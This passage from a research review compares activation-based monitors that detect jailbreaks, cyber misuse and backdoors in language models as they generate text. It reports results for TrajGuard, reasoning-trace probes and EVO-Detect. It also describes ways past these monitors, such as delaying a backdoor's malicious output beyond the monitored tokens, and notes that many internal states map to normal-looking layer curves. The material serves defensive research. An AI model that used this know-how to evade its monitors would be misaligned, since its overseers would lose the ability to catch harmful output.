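Min and colleagues' monitor and HERALD both measure the last token of the prompt. This gives the operator a chance to stop an attack before the user sees any of the reply, but it misses anything that happens later. For example, a model might begin with a harmless explanation and become more specific as it writes, or an agent might be halfway through a task when it opens an email containing malicious instructions. The operator could measure a new layer curve after each email or tool result, but the reply itself would still go unmonitored.

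*TrajGuard* monitors the reply as the model writes it. Its researchers used 8,000 harmless and 10,000 malicious instructions to estimate the usual hidden states of each group at eight selected layers. For every new token, the monitor calculates

$$r_{l,t} = d^{\text{harmless}}_{l,t} - d^{\text{malicious}}_{l,t}$$

where each $d$ is a Mahalanobis distance from one of the groups at layer $l$. A positive value means that the token's hidden state is closer to the malicious instructions. The monitor smooths these values over eight tokens, averages them over the layers and then applies a moving average. If the result stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, generation pauses. A language model, by default the monitored model itself, then reads the prompt and the partial reply and decides whether to continue.

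The researchers tested twelve kinds of jailbreak. Average attack success was:

| Model | No defence | Qwen3Guard | TrajGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52% | 7% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 8% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 9% | 10% |
| Vicuna-7B | 75% | 8% | 5% |

Qwen3Guard, a separate safety model, received only the prompt, so TrajGuard had the advantage of using part of the reply. For most attacks, TrajGuard stopped the model after an average of 18 to 33 tokens. It needed about 86 for DeepInception, which hides a request inside layers of fiction. By then, some of the harmful reply could have reached the user unless the service held back the text.

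Removing the language-model judge raised the false-positive rate on Vicuna-7B from 1.0% to 18.4%. Running only the judge, every 40 tokens, also gave a rate of 1.0% but took about four times as long as the complete system. Using the hidden states to decide when to call the judge therefore mainly saved computation. The comparison did not include how many attacks the judge alone would stop.

Reasoning models give monitors more time, because they write out their reasoning before the answer. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) ran a probe at every token of the prompt and the reasoning to predict whether the final answer would be harmful. The probe combined about a dozen layers. A second classifier then used features of the curve of probe scores, such as its trend, variability and final value.

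They compared this classifier with a single probe score for the whole text in 112 combinations of model, training data and test data. In the 34 combinations where the single score had an AUROC below 0.70, the curve features raised the AUROC by an average of 0.217. They added little where the probe already worked well. On the test split of the probe's own training dataset, the gain was at most 0.020 for the five Llama and Qwen models.

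Some of the large gains may come partly from correcting a misleading score, as well as from using the shape of the curve. For one Gemma model, the single score had an AUROC of 0.307 on unfamiliar data, and the curve features raised it to 0.802. Simply reversing the single score would have given 0.693.

At a false-positive rate of 5%, both the single score and the curve features detected only about 40% of the most interesting cases, in which the written reasoning looks safe but the answer is harmful. Detection of harmful answers in general improved gradually throughout the reasoning, while detection of mathematical errors was close to its best after the first 5% of the reasoning. Measured in tokens, however, detection of harm levelled off earlier, after about 1,000 tokens, while detection of mathematical errors was still improving at 4,000.

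Using only the last token worked badly in this setting, with an average AUROC of 0.720 compared with 0.925 when the probe took the maximum over all tokens. The probe's output also changed by an average of 0.26 between neighbouring tokens, on a scale from 0 to 1. It would be worth checking whether layer curves vary this much too, because a curve from the last token alone could then depend heavily on punctuation or the final word.

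*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) trained a monitor to follow entire agent sessions. The monitor reduces the hidden states at several layers to a short list of features, and a small recurrent network carries information from one token to the next. The training labels apply to individual requests, actions and explanations, so the monitor can learn that a harmful request may lead to a harmless refusal. It detected 93.1% of harmful passages with a threshold that flagged at most 5% of difficult harmless sessions, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text.

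In a replay of recorded attacks, the monitor reduced their success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. The lower figure counts an attack as blocked if the alarm comes at any point before the response ends, which in practice may be too late.

A monitor that can raise an alarm at any token also has many more chances to raise a false one. If the chance of a false alarm is 0.01% per token and the tokens are independent, a 10,000-token reply has a 63% chance of triggering at least one. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, but the operator still needs to set the threshold for whole sessions, as Alfano and colleagues did.

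### The first few output tokens and backdoors

Following the output can also help with backdoors. *Beyond Static Cues* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents EVO-Detect, which searches a fine-tuning dataset for examples that plant a backdoor in models that process both images and text. It therefore works offline and does not monitor requests.

For each of the first few output tokens, EVO-Detect measures how attention divides between the image and the text. It also removes the image and then the text, and measures how much the next-token probabilities change. If removing the image barely changes them when the question is about a picture, a trigger in the text may be controlling the answer. The system compares these measurements with those of known harmless examples, including some with disturbances such as visual noise.

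Tracking five tokens worked much better than using only the first. These are the F1 scores on Qwen3-VL, a model from the Qwen family:

| Type of trigger | 1 token | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 7 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 24.6% | 42.7% | 96.6% | 92.1% |
| Text | 18.9% | 65.4% | 87.3% | 86.6% |
| Both together | 22.7% | 64.2% | 82.9% | 83.6% |

An attacker can delay the malicious output beyond the monitored tokens. With a delay of seven tokens and a trigger in both image and text, attacks succeeded 43.3% of the time after EVO-Detect filtered the data using five tokens. Extending the window to twelve tokens lowered this to 3.3%. The researchers suggest a longer or sliding window for high-risk data.

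These results don't mean that a layer curve at the last prompt token would miss the same backdoors. EVO-Detect measures attention and output probabilities, whereas Min and colleagues found many backdoors from hidden states before the first output token. Researchers could test this directly by measuring layer curves at each of the first five output tokens and checking how much the later ones improve detection.

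### Memory, latency and access

The reported costs come from different models and hardware, so they show only rough orders of magnitude:

| Monitor | What it needs from the model | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | Last prompt token, every layer | Under 0.1% extra inference time |
| *TrajGuard* | Every reply token, eight layers | 5.2 ms per token, including the judge |
| Alfano and colleagues | Every token, several layers | 0.6% less throughput, plus one extra GPU |
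| Chrabąszcz and colleagues | Every token, about a dozen layers | A probe with 46 to 86 million parameters |
| Huang and colleagues | Attention and output probabilities, with image or text removed | About 4 seconds per example, offline |

By comparison, Qwen3Guard and another text-based guard added about 40 ms per token in TrajGuard's tests.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu also timed their detectors on Llama-3.3-70B. With the hidden states already in memory, SAPLMA took 111 ms per prompt and used 635 MB, while DRIFT took about 1.2 seconds and used 4.2 GB. These times probably depend more on the software than on the methods. DRIFT's final step multiplies 49,164 features by their weights, which a modern processor can do in well under a millisecond.

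Once the layer scores are available, analysing them as a curve takes almost no computation. Functional PCA on 28 scores takes a few hundred multiplications. Most of the work is in extracting the hidden states from the software that runs the model, which every monitor based on them has to do. Min and colleagues' method also needs the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate at each layer, which take up about 1 MB for Llama-3-8B.

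Layer curves take much less storage than hidden states. Storing every hidden state of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for a 1,000-token text takes about 200 MB at two bytes per number, while storing one layer curve per token for the same text takes about 56 kB. An operator could therefore keep months of curves to track changes in normal traffic and adjust thresholds. But an operator who kept only the curves could not use them to train a new probe, because that requires the original hidden states.

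All the monitors in the table need access to the model's internals, so a customer who uses a company's interface can't run any of them.

### Attackers who adapt

Attackers have defeated several kinds of activation monitor, so good results against a fixed set of attacks are not enough. The TrajGuard paper acknowledges that an attacker with full access to the model and the monitor might evade it, and *What Intermediate Layers Know* leaves tests against such attackers to future work. Only one of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues checked included attackers who adapted to the detector.

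Zhang and colleagues' neighbour ranks and Min and colleagues' displacement distances have had some tests of this kind, with mixed results. No published test appears to cover functional PCA scores, registered curves or HERALD's shape features, and it is hard to predict how they would do. Having to keep every layer normal might hinder an attacker. But for a model whose hidden states contain about 100,000 numbers, a curve has only 28, so many different internal states produce the same normal-looking curve.
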